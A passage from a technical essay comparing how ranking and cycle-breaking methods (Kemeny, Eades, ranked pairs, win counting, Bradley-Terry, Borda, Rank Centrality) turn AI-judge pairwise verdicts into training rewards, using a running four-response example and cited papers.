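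Ties are common in small groups. In a group of four, only three of the six possible single errors create a cycle, and two of those three each leave three tied Slater orders. Even an exact algorithm is therefore guaranteed to correct only one of the six errors, the one between the best and the worst response. In a group of eight, it is guaranteed to correct 15 of the 28 possible errors. This fits Liu, Zhang and colleagues' finding that errors made up a larger share of the discarded verdicts in larger groups.

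A weak response can also decide how the method ranks the others. Without C, the running example is a pure cycle of A, B and D, and the method gives no basis for ranking any of them first. Adding C, the response nobody would choose, puts A first and D last, because C lost to A and beat D.

Near-copies have a similar effect. Conitzer shows that responses with identical results against all the others act like a single response weighted by their number, and that some Slater order always keeps them together. Suppose the model writes a second response with the same results as D against the other three. Keeping A first now overrides two verdicts, because both copies beat A. Moving A to the end also overrides two, A's wins over B and C, so the two orders tie. With a third copy, the best order is B, C, the three copies of D, and then A. Two extra copies of D, the most cautious response, have moved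 A, the most helpful, from first place to last and put B first. This could matter in practice, because the model being trained writes the whole group and may well produce several near-identical refusals.

### Exact and approximate computation

Kemeny's method is practical for training groups because they are small. Eight responses have only 40,320 possible orders, and a computer can check them all. The method has a reputation for being slow, and large cases can be hard. Conitzer proved that finding a Slater order is NP-hard even when no pairs are tied, so no known algorithm is guaranteed to solve large cases quickly.

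There is also a faster exact method. The best order of any set must end with some response, and the rest must be in their own best order. A program can therefore solve all the smaller sets first and build up:

best(S) = minimum over x in S of [ best(S without x) + votes that preferred x to the other members of S ]

For eight responses this takes 256 sets, including the empty one. For 16 it takes 65,536, which is still easy to compute. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) ranks 16 candidates and uses an approximation because there are 21 trillion possible orders, but a problem of that size doesn't need an approximation.

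The approximation in that paper is Soft Condorcet Optimization, which Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents*, developed for comparing AI systems across many tasks. It gives each alternative a rating θ and replaces the yes-or-no count of contradicted votes with a smooth curve:

loss = sum over all pairs of N(a, b) · 1 / (1 + exp((θ(a) − θ(b))/τ))

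A vote for a over b adds almost nothing to the loss if a's rating is much higher than b's, and almost one if it is much lower. The temperature τ sets how sharply the loss changes between these extremes. Because the loss is smooth, a computer can reduce it by gradient descent, which makes a series of small adjustments to the ratings.

The formula resembles the Bradley-Terry model but treats upsets differently. When a Bradley-Terry fit contradicts a vote, the penalty keeps growing with the gap between the scores. In Soft Condorcet Optimization, the penalty never exceeds one, so the method can ignore an upset completely. Lanctot and colleagues give an example with five votes, two ranking the options X, Y, Z and three ranking them Z, X, Y. Z is the Condorcet winner because it beats each of the others 3–2. Soft Condorcet Optimization ranks Z first, but Elo, the chess rating system built on the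 same kind of formula as Bradley-Terry, ranks X first because X wins seven of the 15 single comparisons and Z wins only six. Lanctot and colleagues also prove that a Condorcet winner always gets the highest allowed rating if the computer finds the true minimum of the loss.

Gradient descent may not find that minimum, because the loss can have several low points. In tests on PrefLib, an archive of real elections and rankings, the method ranked the Condorcet winner first in 92–100% of cases with up to 500 alternatives, but in only 56% of larger cases. For up to ten alternatives, Lanctot and colleagues could compare the results with exact Kemeny orders. On average, the two orders disagreed on 0% to 4.3% of pairs, depending on the number of alternatives. With eight alternatives, they disagreed on 3.2%, or about one of the 28 pairs. That is a good approximation, but finding the exact order for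 a training group of eight takes little compute.

The method is more useful when many comparisons are missing. In simulated tournaments with 20 players, it came closest to the true ranking when at least 59% of the pairs had never met. Lanctot and colleagues also tested it on 31,049 games of Diplomacy, a seven-player board game, with 52,958 players. On games held back for testing, it put an average of 8.10 of the 21 pairs of players in each game in the wrong order, compared with 8.34 for Elo. A variant with a single low point did slightly better, at 8.05, but it loses the guarantee about Condorcet winners and ranks X first in the five-vote example.

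Using these ratings as rewards would also be a problem, because the loss is designed to get the order right and the gaps between ratings have no clear meaning. In the five-vote example, with ratings limited to between −1.5 and 1.5, Z gets 1.5, X gets 1.39 and Y gets −1.5. The advantage formula would turn these into 0.74, 0.67 and −1.41, so training would encourage Z, the Condorcet winner, hardly more than X.

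The ratings also apply only to a fixed set of alternatives. *Approximating Condorcet Ordering for Vector-valued Mathematical Morphology* (2025), a paper on ordering sets of vectors, points out that replacing the set means solving the problem again. In training, every prompt produces a new group of responses, so the computer would have to repeat the optimisation for each group. A developer could instead use the same loss to train a reward model, which could then score responses it had never seen. Lanctot and colleagues leave applying their method to language model training for future work.

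## What do greedy methods favour?

A greedy method builds a ranking one step at a time without revising earlier steps. The best-known one starts with the response that has won the most comparisons. When several responses tie for the best record, the software needs a tie-breaking rule, which can decide which response training encourages. Ties are common in small groups. In a group of four with a verdict for every pair, every cycle produces a tie.

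### The Eades procedure

Eades, Lin and Smyth (1993), in *A fast and effective heuristic for the feedback arc set problem*, published the procedure that the main greedy systems for AI feedback use. It fills a ranking from both ends:

1. If a response has no wins against the others still waiting, place it at the back, just ahead of any already there.
2. If a response has no losses against the others still waiting, place it at the front, just behind any already there.
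3. If there is no response of either kind, take the one with the most wins minus losses and place it next at the front.
4. Ignore the comparisons of every response already placed, and repeat until none is left.

The procedure then overrides every verdict in which a lower-placed response beat a higher-placed one.

A Condorcet winner has no losses, so it always comes first. If a full tournament has no Condorcet winner, a response with the most wins comes first. Kemeny's method requires only that the top response win at least half of its comparisons.

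The procedure's running time grows in proportion to the number of arrows, so it suits very large graphs. Eades and colleagues describe their limit on the number of deleted arrows as good but not optimal. The limit compares best with those of rival methods on sparse graphs, where most pairs have no arrow, and *Hierarchical self-organization of non-cooperating individuals* (2013) also recommends the procedure for such graphs. A tournament has an arrow for every pair, so it is not sparse. Speed also matters little for a training group of eight, because a computer can find the exact Kemeny order.

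### A tie at the first step

In the running example, every response has at least one win and one loss, so the procedure goes straight to its third step. A and B each have two wins and one loss. If the software takes A, the other three form a clear ranking, and the result is the Kemeny order A, B, C, D, which overrides only D's win over A.

If it takes B, the remaining three form a cycle in which A beats C, C beats D and D beats A. Their records are equal, so the software has to break a second tie, and every choice overrides two verdicts. The table shows the advantages that follow if the reward is each response's wins minus losses over the remaining verdicts:

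| Taken at the ties | Order | Verdicts overridden | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A, B, C, D | 1 | 1.26 | 0.63 | −0.63 | −1.26 |
| B, then A | B, A, C, D | 2 | 0.63 | 1.26 | −0.63 | −1.26 |
| B, then C | B, C, D, A | 2 | −0.82 | 1.63 | 0 | −0.82 |
| B, then D | B, D, A, C | 2 | 0 | 1.41 | −1.41 | 0 |

With the same verdicts, A, the helpful but inaccurate response, can have the highest advantage in the group or share the lowest, depending on how the software breaks two ties. If it breaks both at random, B, the all-rounder, has the highest average advantage, at 1.03 compared with 0.60 for A, although the Kemeny order puts A first.

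The order B, A, C, D also contains an obvious mistake, because it places A directly below B even though A beat B. Swapping the two would give the Kemeny order. A final pass that swaps such neighbours would correct the mistake, but the procedure doesn't include one.

If all four responses in a full group belong to one cycle, the arrows always have the same pattern as in the running example. In any other full group of four with a cycle, one response beats or loses to all the rest, and the other three form a cycle with equal records. Tie-breaking therefore affects the result in every full group of four that contains a cycle. If the only wrong verdict is between the best and worst of the four responses, an exact algorithm always corrects it, while the Eades procedure with random tie-breaking corrects it only half the time.

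### Ranked pairs

Ranked pairs works through verdicts rather than responses. It accepts them in decreasing order of margin, skipping any that would complete a cycle with those already accepted (Döring, Malanowski and Neubert, 2025, *Cost-Free Neutrality for the River Method*). It therefore favours verdicts with larger margins.

This can lead to a different result from Kemeny's method. Suppose the judge compares each pair in the running example nine times. B beats C 9–0, B and C each beat D 8–1, D beats A 7–2, and A beats both B and C 6–3. Ranked pairs accepts D's win over A before it reaches A's two wins, which it must then skip, so the order is B, C, D, A. The skipped verdicts have a combined margin of six votes. Kemeny's method instead overrides D's win over A, which has a margin of five, and puts A first. Kemeny's method will override a strong verdict to keep several weaker ones if their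 margins add up to more, which ranked pairs never does.

With the original votes, one from each criterion, ranked pairs first accepts B's unanimous win over C. The other five verdicts are all 2–1, so the result depends on the order in which the software takes them. It can be A, B, C, D; B, C, D, A; D, A, B, C; or B, D, A, C. The first three are the rankings by helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness.

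One established remedy is to break ties using a single voter's ranking. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (2025) explains that Tideman, who introduced ranked pairs, originally accepted every candidate that could win under some tie-breaking order. Zavist and Tideman later showed that near-copies of a candidate could affect that version's result. Their alternative first takes the tied pairs that include the chosen voter's favourite, then the remaining tied pairs that include the second favourite, and so on.

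In the running example, breaking ties by helpfulness under this rule puts the least helpful response first. The software settles A's comparisons first, accepting A's wins over B and C and A's loss to D. It then has to skip B's and C's wins over D, so the ranking is D, A, B, C. Breaking ties by accuracy returns the helpfulness ranking, and breaking them by harmlessness returns the accuracy ranking. A developer who chose a criterion to break ties, expecting it to have more influence, could reduce its influence instead.

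If the software stores only the winner of each pair, all the margins are equal and the tie-breaking order determines the ranking. It could then accept C's win over D, D's win over A and A's win over B, and skip B's win over C because it would complete the loop. C would then rank first, even though B is better than C on every criterion. Keeping the vote counts prevents this, because B's unanimous win is always accepted first.

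### Pivot methods

A pivot method picks one response, ranks the responses that beat it above it and the responses it beat below it, then repeats this within each group. The final ranking keeps every verdict that involves the first pivot, so the choice of pivot determines which comparisons are guaranteed to be preserved.

In the running example, choosing B or C as the first pivot gives the ranking A, B, C, D. Choosing A puts D in front and B and C behind, which gives D, A, B, C. Choosing D gives B, C, D, A. Choosing a response as the pivot doesn't help it win, since A comes second when it is the pivot and D comes third.

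With random choices, all three methods return the Kemeny order half the time. They differ in what they put first otherwise:

| Method, with random choices | A first | B first | D first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eades procedure | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Ranked pairs | 50% | 32% | 18% |
| Pivot method | 50% | 25% | 25% |

The Eades procedure never puts D first because D has only one win. The other two methods don't require a good overall record, so they sometimes give the cautious, unhelpful response the highest reward.

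### When tie-breaking adds noise or bias

The effect is clearest in a pure cycle, where A beats B, B beats D and D beats A. Each response has one win and one loss. If the Eades procedure takes A first, it discards D's win over A and ranks the responses A, B, D. The remaining wins minus losses are 1, 0 and −1, and the advantages are 1.22, 0 and −1.22. Nothing in the verdicts justifies this difference, because the procedure would have ranked B or D first if the software had taken that response first.

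If the software considers the responses in random order, each of the three has an equal chance of getting the high, middle or low advantage. The effects cancel out over many prompts, but the noise makes individual updates less reliable.

A fixed order is more dangerous if it correlates with a property of the responses. For example, if the model writes its responses in parallel and the software lists them as they finish, short responses will tend to come first, and a rule that breaks ties by taking the first response will favour them. If a group contains responses from several models, listed by name, the rule may favour one of the models. At the cycle rate of 6.7% measured for Qwen3-32B in groups of four, a bias like this could affect about one prompt in 15, always in the same direction.

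*The River Method* (2025) notes that every deterministic tie-breaker must violate either neutrality (treating all candidates alike) or anonymity (treating all voters alike). If the responses are the candidates and the criteria are the voters, such a tie-breaker has to favour either some responses or some criteria.

*Practical Algorithms for STV and Ranked Pairs with Parallel Universes Tiebreaking* (2018) also objects to random tie-breaking, since an election shouldn't depend on chance. This objection is weaker in training, because training breaks ties on many prompts rather than once, and random choices don't favour any kind of response in the long run.

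A developer could instead consider every tie-breaking order and keep all the responses that win under at least one. This can be slow for ranked pairs, where the problem is NP-complete. Döring and colleagues give a fast algorithm for River, a related method that accepts at most one defeat for each alternative. In the running example, both methods would return A, B and D as joint winners. That result is neutral, but it rules out only C, so the developer must still choose among the other three.

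### Topological Consensus Rewards

The training pipeline from the first section was introduced in *Taming the Judge* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) as Deconflicted Graph Rewards. A later version of the paper, *Voting with the Graph*, calls it Topological Consensus Rewards. The software orders the responses, removes the verdicts that contradict the order, and scores each response by its remaining wins minus losses.

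The descriptions of the ordering step differ. The text of the later version gives the Eades procedure, but the caption of its main diagram describes sorting the responses once by wins minus losses. The earlier version specifies an exhaustive search for the smallest set of deletions for groups of up to ten, and the Eades procedure for larger ones. None of these descriptions includes a rule for breaking ties.

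In the running example, exhaustive search always finds the order A, B, C, D. The Eades procedure with random tie-breaking finds it half the time. Sorting once leaves ties between A and B and between C and D, so it finds this order only a quarter of the time and can override as many as three verdicts.

The theory behind the method doesn't quite match the procedure either. Liu, Zhang and colleagues base the theory on the number of cycles each verdict appears in, which in the running example would single out D's win over A for removal. The Eades procedure counts wins and losses instead, and A and B tie. The researchers say the two approaches have a similar effect because both target verdicts that conflict with the overall order. That is plausible for large groups with a clear ranking, but in this example only the cycle count identifies the verdict to remove.

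The main evidence that the greedy procedure removes the right verdicts is the simulation described earlier, which covered 25 combinations of group size and judge accuracy, each run 1,000 times. On average, 85.2% of the removed verdicts were errors. The figure was 79.1% when the judge was right 70% of the time and reached 89.4% when it was right 85% of the time. Elsewhere in the same appendix, Liu, Zhang and colleagues give a range of 50–70% "in practice" and don't explain the difference. Both figures cover only the removed verdicts, so neither measures how many errors stayed in the graph and affected the rewards.

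The results are much weaker for small groups. A group of four has only 64 possible sets of verdicts, few enough to calculate exactly what share of the removed verdicts are errors. That share is 44% if 20% of verdicts are wrong and the Eades procedure breaks ties at random, and it falls to 38% when errors are very rare. Removal still targets errors better than chance would, but most of the verdicts it discards are correct. The paper recommends groups of at least eight for its theory, although the models in its own tests of group size were trained with four to seven responses per prompt.

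### GED

GED (Preference Graph Ensemble and Denoise) is Hu and colleagues' method for combining several AI judges. The first section described it as a way to choose a response to imitate. The conference version, *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators*, renames it PGED. Each arrow's weight reflects how many judges support it. The software applies the Eades procedure, using the total weight of a response's wins minus that of its losses, and deletes the arrows that point backwards. It then ranks each response by its number of descendants, the responses reachable from it along the remaining arrows.

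The weights can change which response comes first. If the three criteria in the running example act as three judges, votes for minus votes against come to +3 for B, +1 for A, −1 for D and −3 for C. The weighted procedure therefore puts B first at its greedy step and cannot produce the order A, B, C, D there. Every order it can produce at that step contradicts seven votes, one more than the Kemeny order. In this example, the greedy method favours the response with the most total votes over the ranking with the fewest contradictions.

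The software breaks ties in the final ranking by the lexicographic order of the responses' labels, which can decide which response ranks first. Suppose a single judge gives the verdicts of the running example, and the greedy step takes B and then A. The software deletes A's win over B. A and B can then each reach only C and D, so they tie with two descendants each, and A ranks first because of its label. If the labels had been swapped, the model would have learned to copy the other response. This only adds noise when labels are assigned at random, but it would introduce a bias if labels identified the source of a response.

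Hu and colleagues illustrate the method with graphs of ten responses to programming problems. For one graph, they list three cycles and report that deleting response 4's win over response 3 breaks every cycle in the graph, and that no other single deletion would. Response 9's win over response 4 is also in all three listed cycles, so the graph presumably has other cycles that they don't list. If it had only those three, the two deletions would break the same number of cycles but support different orders.

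The paper also includes a theorem about recovering the true order. It assumes that N judges make independent errors, and that each gets any given pair wrong with probability 1/2 − ε. If the responses have a complete true ranking with M pairs, the theorem reduces to

P(recovery) ≥ 1 − 2M · exp(−Nε²/2)

A further term covers pairs that have no true order. The chance of failure falls quickly as the number of judges grows, but the guarantee requires far more judges than the experiments used. For ten responses, which form 45 pairs, the formula requires 167 judges to guarantee a 95% chance of recovery if each judge is wrong 20% of the time. The main response-selection experiments used three judges. With that number, the formula's lower limit on the chance of recovery is below zero even if the judges never make a mistake.

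The proof covers an exact solution, while the software uses the greedy approximation. For a complete ranking, the proof doesn't depend on the cycle-breaking step. With enough judges, every majority verdict is probably right, so the verdicts contain no cycles and they give the order directly. The theorem is therefore a better argument for asking more judges than for breaking cycles in a particular way. It also depends on the judges making different mistakes, since extra judges can't correct a bias they all share.

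## What does counting wins favour?

Counting wins favours responses that beat many others, regardless of which ones they beat. A response's Copeland score is the number of others it beats. The score is named after the mathematician Arthur Copeland, who proposed the method in 1951, although the philosopher Ramon Llull had described it in 1299. The method doesn't search for an order or discard any verdicts, so it can be easy to miss that using it is still a choice about how to handle cycles.

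### Scores and ties

In the running example, A and B tie with two wins each, and C and D tie with one. The advantages are 1 for A and B and −1 for C and D. Training would encourage A, the most helpful response, and B, the all-rounder, equally. It would discourage D, the most cautious response, as strongly as C, which is worse than B on every criterion.

Some pipelines use net wins instead. In a full tournament of n responses, a response with w wins has 2w − (n − 1) net wins, so net wins give the same order and advantages as wins. The pipeline of Liu, Zhang and colleagues would use this score if it skipped its deletion step. Deleting D's win over A raises A's net wins from 1 to 2 and lowers D's from −1 to −2, which breaks the ties between A and B and between C and D.

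Counting wins turns every cycle into at least one tie. *Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip* (2026) points out that the smallest gap between two net-win scores is always 0 or 2. If the gap is 2, all the scores differ, so the numbers of wins in a group of n are n − 1, n − 2 and so on down to 0. This can happen only if there is no cycle, so a cycle always produces a gap of 0, which is a tie. In a group of four without a Condorcet winner, the tie always includes first place.

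Ties in win counts matter less than ties in the Eades procedure, because GRPO can give two responses the same advantage. Rejection sampling still needs a tie-breaking rule, since it trains the model on only one response.

Ties also limit the damage from a single wrong verdict. In a clear ranking, each response has one win fewer than the response above it, and an error moves one win from the better response to the worse. If the two are neighbours, they swap places. If they are further apart, the better one drops level with the response below it and the worse one rises level with the response above it, but nothing overtakes a better response. Suppose the true order is A, B, C, D and D's win over A is an error. The scores change from 3, 2, 1, 0 to 2, 2, 1, 1. Kemeny's method would recover the true order, while counting wins leaves A tied with B and C tied with D.

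Counting wins also can't rank C equal to or above B, as ranked pairs can when the software stores only winners. If every criterion ranks one response above another, the first beats the second and everything the second beats, so it has at least one more win.

### Why every win counts the same

A's wins look more impressive than B's because A beat B, which has two wins, while B beat C and D, which have one each. Similarly, D's only win was over A, while C's was over D. The Copeland score doesn't reflect these differences.

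The economist Ariel Rubinstein proved in 1980 that counting wins is the only method of ranking full tournaments that satisfies three conditions. The ranking must not depend on the participants' names. A participant ranked level with or ahead of another must end up strictly ahead if one of its losses becomes a win. The order of two participants must not depend on matches between others. *An impossibility theorem for paired comparisons* (2016) calls this last condition independence of irrelevant matches.

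Kemeny's method fails the last condition. In the running example, its only best order puts A above B. If D had beaten C, three orders would tie for best, including one with B above A, so the method would no longer have a reason to rank A higher, even though the changed comparison involves neither A nor B. If the software counts wins instead, A and B have two each whether C or D wins their comparison.

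Independence also rules out extra credit for beating a strong opponent, because the opponent's strength depends on its results against others. A developer who wants D's win over A to count for more than C's win over D has to give up independence.

### How C changes the result

Even with independence, the ranking can still change when responses are added or removed. Without C, responses A, B and D have one win each, and every advantage is zero. Adding C gives A and B a second win each but leaves D with one. D's advantage falls from 0 to −1, although neither D nor its results against A and B have changed.

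C comes directly below B on all three criteria, so it is effectively a slightly worse copy of B. Like B, it loses to A and beats D. Adding C therefore gives A another win and D another loss, which only repeat their results against B, and gives B a win over its own copy.

Whether counting wins is reasonable depends on why the cycle exists. If the verdicts are noisy measurements of one quality, D's loss to C is further evidence that D is weak. If the criteria conflict, that loss mostly repeats D's loss to B, because D loses to both B and C on helpfulness and accuracy and beats both on harmlessness.

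Copies of D have the opposite effect. Suppose the model writes a second response with the same results as D, and the two copies tie, earning half a point each. B now has three wins, A and C have two, and the copies have 1.5 each. A's advantage falls from 1 to 0. With a third copy, C has three wins and A still has two, so C ranks above A, the most helpful response, even though B beats C on every criterion. Kemeny's method is also sensitive to copies of D, but under win counting a single extra copy removes all of A's encouragement.

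### Fitting a reward model also counts wins

A pipeline can rank responses by their number of wins even if none of its code counts wins. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) prove in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that a Bradley-Terry model ranks responses by Copeland score if the data contain exactly one verdict for every pair.

The proof starts from the scores that fit the data best. At the best fit, a small change to any score no longer improves the fit, which means that for every response i

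wins(i) = sum over all other responses j of 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(i) − r(j))))

The left side is the number of wins in the data, and the right side is the number the formula predicts. Suppose X has a higher score than Y. The formula gives X a better chance than Y against every response besides the two of them, and a better than even chance against Y, so X's predicted total is higher than Y's. The predicted and actual totals are equal, so X also has more wins in the data. By the same reasoning, responses with equal scores have equal numbers of wins.

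In the running example, the best fit gives A and B a score of 0.55 and C and D a score of −0.55. The model then predicts that A would beat D 75% of the time, although D won their only comparison. A developer who fits a reward model to these six verdicts without a separate cycle-breaking step has still chosen a way to break cycles, and it overrides D's win over A.

Xiao and colleagues use the theorem to explain why reinforcement learning from human feedback works well in practice, even though earlier papers showed that its reward models can fail to rank a Condorcet winner first. With one verdict per pair, a Condorcet winner has the most wins, so it gets the highest score. They call this good behaviour largely incidental, since developers collect one verdict per pair mainly to save money.

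The theorem needs a small repair in exactly these cases. A Condorcet winner has n − 1 wins, but the predicted total is always less than n − 1, because no finite score gives a 100% chance of winning. The fit keeps improving as the winner's score rises, so there is no best fit. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, avoid this problem by adding a penalty for large scores. The condition for the best fit becomes

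wins(i) = λ · r(i) + the predicted number of wins

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The right side still rises with the score, so the ranking still follows the number of wins.

Another assumption is that the fit can give each response any score. A real reward model calculates scores from the text, using the same neural network for every prompt, so it may be unable to match the win counts for one group. Xiao and colleagues cite a proof that linear reward models can rank responses differently from the majority even when every pair has the same number of comparisons.

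The theorem probably describes AI judges better than the human labelling that Xiao and colleagues had in mind. They refer to OpenAI's procedure, in which labellers received four to nine responses to rank. A labeller who ranks all the responses can't produce a cycle, and any sensible method will return that ranking. Xiao and colleagues reply that they know of no rule requiring a complete ranking. An AI judge that decides each pair separately fits the theorem's assumption without this difficulty. Some public datasets contain only two responses per prompt, so cycles can't occur within a prompt.

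### Missing and repeated comparisons

When some comparisons are missing, the choice of which pairs to compare can decide which response ranks first. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) shows this with a cycle of three options. If the data omit one pair, the other two comparisons form a chain, and the reward model ranks the options in that order.

The same thing happens with A, B and D. Leaving out the comparison of D against A puts A first, leaving out A against B puts B first, and leaving out B against D puts D first. Collecting more votes on the remaining pairs wouldn't help. If the data contain all three votes on A against B and on B against D, but none on D against A, the fitted model gives A an 80% chance of beating D, even though D beats A on two of the three criteria.

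Ring comparisons leave out pairs by design. In the running example, the alphabetical ring produces equal fitted scores because it omits the two verdicts that put A and B ahead in the full tournament.

Repeated comparisons can also change the ranking. Suppose a dataset contains a cycle in which A beats B once, D beats A once and B beats D three times. The best-fitting scores are about 0.64 for B, 0 for A and −0.64 for D. B ranks above A, despite losing to A, because B's win over D is counted three times. Xiao and colleagues cite an earlier counterexample in which uneven sampling makes a reward model contradict the majority even when there is no cycle.

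A response that met only weak opponents can collect many wins, so raw win counts don't solve the problem. *An impossibility theorem for paired comparisons* proves that, for comparison data in general, no scoring method satisfies both independence of irrelevant matches and a natural monotonicity condition. Rubinstein's argument for counting wins therefore doesn't carry over from full tournaments to pipelines that skip pairs.

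### Majority voting before fitting

If several raters or criteria vote on each pair, a developer can fit the reward model to every vote or first reduce the votes to a majority verdict, and the two choices give different rankings. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a model fitted to every vote ranks responses by Borda count if the data cover all pairs equally. The proof is essentially the same as for the Copeland score, with shares of votes in place of wins.

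In the running example, the two choices lead to these results if the counts serve as rewards:

| Response | Votes won (Borda count) | Advantage | Verdicts won (Copeland score) | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.45 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 6 | 1.34 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 3 | −1.34 | 1 | −1 |
| D | 4 | −0.45 | 1 | −1 |

Taking the majority first removes B's lead over A, because B's unanimous win over C now counts the same as a 2–1 win. It also removes D's lead over C. It more than doubles the encouragement for A, the least accurate response, and the discouragement for D, the least harmful response.

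Borda count favours responses with a good average position. When each criterion ranks all the responses, a response's count is the number ranked below it, added up over the criteria. B has two responses below it on helpfulness, three on accuracy and one on harmlessness, for a count of six. A has three, none and two, for a count of five. The full Borda order, B, A, D, C, overrides three of the six majority verdicts, while the Kemeny order overrides one.

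The count also depends on which responses are present. A, B and D would have three votes each without C. Including C adds three votes to B, two to A and one to D, so their Borda order depends entirely on how well they did against C, the response nobody would choose.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give a case in which Borda count produces a worse result than majority voting. Option *a* has a value of 10 for 60% of people and 0 for the rest. Option *b* has a value of 3 for 90% of people and 1 for the rest, and option *c* has a value of 2 for everyone. Option *a* has the highest average value and beats each of the others with 60% of the votes. But *b* beats *c* with 90%, which gives *b* the highest Borda count, so a reward model fitted to every vote would rank *b* first. A reward model fitted to the majority choice for each pair would rank *a* first.

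They also tested the theorem on artificial data. Each option had a position on a scale from 0 to 1. Options below 0.8 were always worth their position, while options above 0.8 were equally likely to be worth twice their position or nothing. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count rather than the average value. The Borda count favours an option always worth 0.79, which wins about 89% of its comparisons, over one worth 0.9 on average, which wins only about half.

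Xiao and colleagues recommend majority voting, which they call Copeland RLHF. They prove that it meets four conditions:

- A response that every voter prefers to another never ranks below it.
- A response that more than half of the voters rank first comes first.
- If the majority verdicts contain no cycle, the method returns their order.
- A Condorcet winner comes first.

Borda count guarantees only the first condition. That is a good argument for majority voting when a majority favourite, a Condorcet winner or a cycle-free order exists, but the running example has none of these. Only the first condition applies there. It requires B not to rank below C, and both methods satisfy it. These conditions therefore give no reason to prefer the tie between A and B to B's lead, or vice versa.

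Majority voting also discards the size of the minority. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. If 80% vote against including this information, a model fitted to every vote scores it 1.39 points lower than the alternative. After majority voting, the data look unanimous, and only the penalty on large scores limits the gap. Neither method takes into account that the information matters much more to the minority.

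Siththaranjan and colleagues also studied conflicting criteria in a real dataset from Anthropic, in which raters judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They trained three reward models and tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness alone scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52.4% of the prompts, compared with 3.7% for the model trained on harmlessness alone and 25.1% for the model trained on both. On ordinary prompts, the model trained on both picked the more helpful response 68.2% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the helpfulness model.

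The researchers attribute the 25.1% to Borda-style counting, in which an answer can make up for being harmful by being very helpful. The experiment shows that combining the two criteria has a downside, but it doesn't compare Borda with Copeland. Raters applied only one criterion to each pair, so no pair had votes on both criteria for a majority rule to combine.

### The ELSPR filter

Counting wins can also determine which comparisons stay in a dataset. Yu and colleagues use a filter called ELSPR to clean training data for AI judges. Inside each looped cluster, ELSPR redraws the arrows so that the response with more wins beats the other, then keeps only the original comparisons that match the new graph. If two responses in a cluster have the same number of wins, the new graph records a tie.

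In the running example, all four responses belong to one cluster. The new graph puts A and B above C and D, with a tie inside each pair. Of the six verdicts, the filter keeps A's win over C and B's wins over C and D. It drops D's win over A because the new graph reverses it, and drops A's win over B and C's win over D because the new graph ties those pairs. The minimum feedback arc set would drop only D's win over A.

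This loss of data has a benefit if cycles come from errors. Suppose one wrong verdict creates a cycle in an otherwise clear ranking. Whatever the size of the group, the filter drops exactly three verdicts, the wrong one and two correct ones, which in a cycle of three is all of them. A minimum feedback arc set would drop only one verdict, but in a cycle of three that can easily be a correct one. Losing two correct verdicts may be acceptable when data are easy to collect.

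The filter handles order-dependent verdicts less convincingly. The graph represents such a verdict as two arrows, so each response gets a full win. Suppose that V reliably beats W, while U's comparisons with both depend on the order. V and U then have two wins each and W has one, even though U doesn't reliably beat either of the others. The new graph puts U above W, so the filter keeps the comparison that U won and drops the one that W won. A judge trained on the result would learn to prefer U to W, which the original judge didn't reliably do.

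The comparisons left after filtering also no longer form a full tournament, so a reward model fitted to them may not rank responses by Copeland score. In the running example, a model fitted to the three remaining comparisons, with a penalty on large scores, would rank the responses B, A, D, C. In the original win counts, A ties with B and C ties with D, so the order within each pair depends on which comparisons the filter removed.

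When criteria conflict, the filter can remove comparisons that contain no error. In an example from Yu and colleagues, three responses that excel in rigour, richness and vividness respectively form a cycle with one win each, so the filter would discard every comparison between them. A judge trained on the remaining data would get no examples from these responses of how to weigh rigour against richness or vividness.

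## What do spectral methods favour?

The best-known spectral method, Rank Centrality, favours responses that beat strong opponents. In the running example, C and D have one win each, but Rank Centrality ranks D higher because D beat A, while C beat D. HodgeRank, another spectral method, gives a full tournament the same ranking as counting net wins.

### A walk from losers to winners

*Rank Centrality* (Negahban, Oh and Shah, 2012) scores responses with a random walk. At each step, the software picks one of the other responses at random. The walk moves to that response if it beat the current one, and otherwise stays put. A response's score is the share of time the walk spends on it in the long run.

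Over a long run, the walk must leave each response as often as it arrives. It leaves through the response's losses and arrives through its wins, so with one verdict per pair

score(i) × losses(i) = sum of the scores of the responses that i beat

In the running example, A lost once and beat B and C, so A's score equals B's plus C's. B's score equals C's plus D's, D's score is twice C's, and A's is twice D's. The only solution that adds up to one is 0.4 for A, 0.3 for B, 0.2 for D and 0.1 for C. A and B have identical records, but A scores higher because one of its wins was over B, the second-strongest response.

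If each criterion votes separately, the walk moves with a probability equal to the share of votes against the current response. The same equation holds with votes in place of verdicts, and B takes the lead:

| Response | Score from verdicts | Advantage | Score from all votes | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 1.34 | 22/74 | 0.52 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.45 | 27/74 | 1.26 |
| C | 0.10 | −1.34 | 9/74 | −1.41 |
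| D | 0.20 | −0.45 | 16/74 | −0.37 |

The order from all votes is the Borda order. The order from verdicts is A, B, D, C. It overrides two verdicts, one more than the Kemeny order does.

### Good wins and bad losses

In the balance equation, a response's score depends on which responses it beat and how many it lost to, but not on which ones it lost to. A's loss to D, a weak response, therefore counts against A no more than B's loss to A counts against B.

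Suppose the judge has the same preferences but names the worse response in each pair, and the software uses the same walk to score badness. The scores are then 0.4 for D, 0.3 for C, 0.2 for A and 0.1 for B, so the order from best to worst is B, A, C, D. B replaces A in first place because B lost only to A, while A lost to D. Counting wins ties A with B and C with D, and the two versions of the walk break both ties in opposite directions. A developer who uses Rank Centrality has therefore chosen, probably without noticing, to give wins over strong responses more weight than losses to weak ones.

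Slutzki and Volij (2002), in *Scoring of Web Pages and Tournaments*, study the same scores under the name "fair bets". A bet on a response pays its opponent's score for each win and costs the response's own score for each loss, and the scores are the prices at which every bet breaks even. They prove that this is the only scoring method that meets three conditions:

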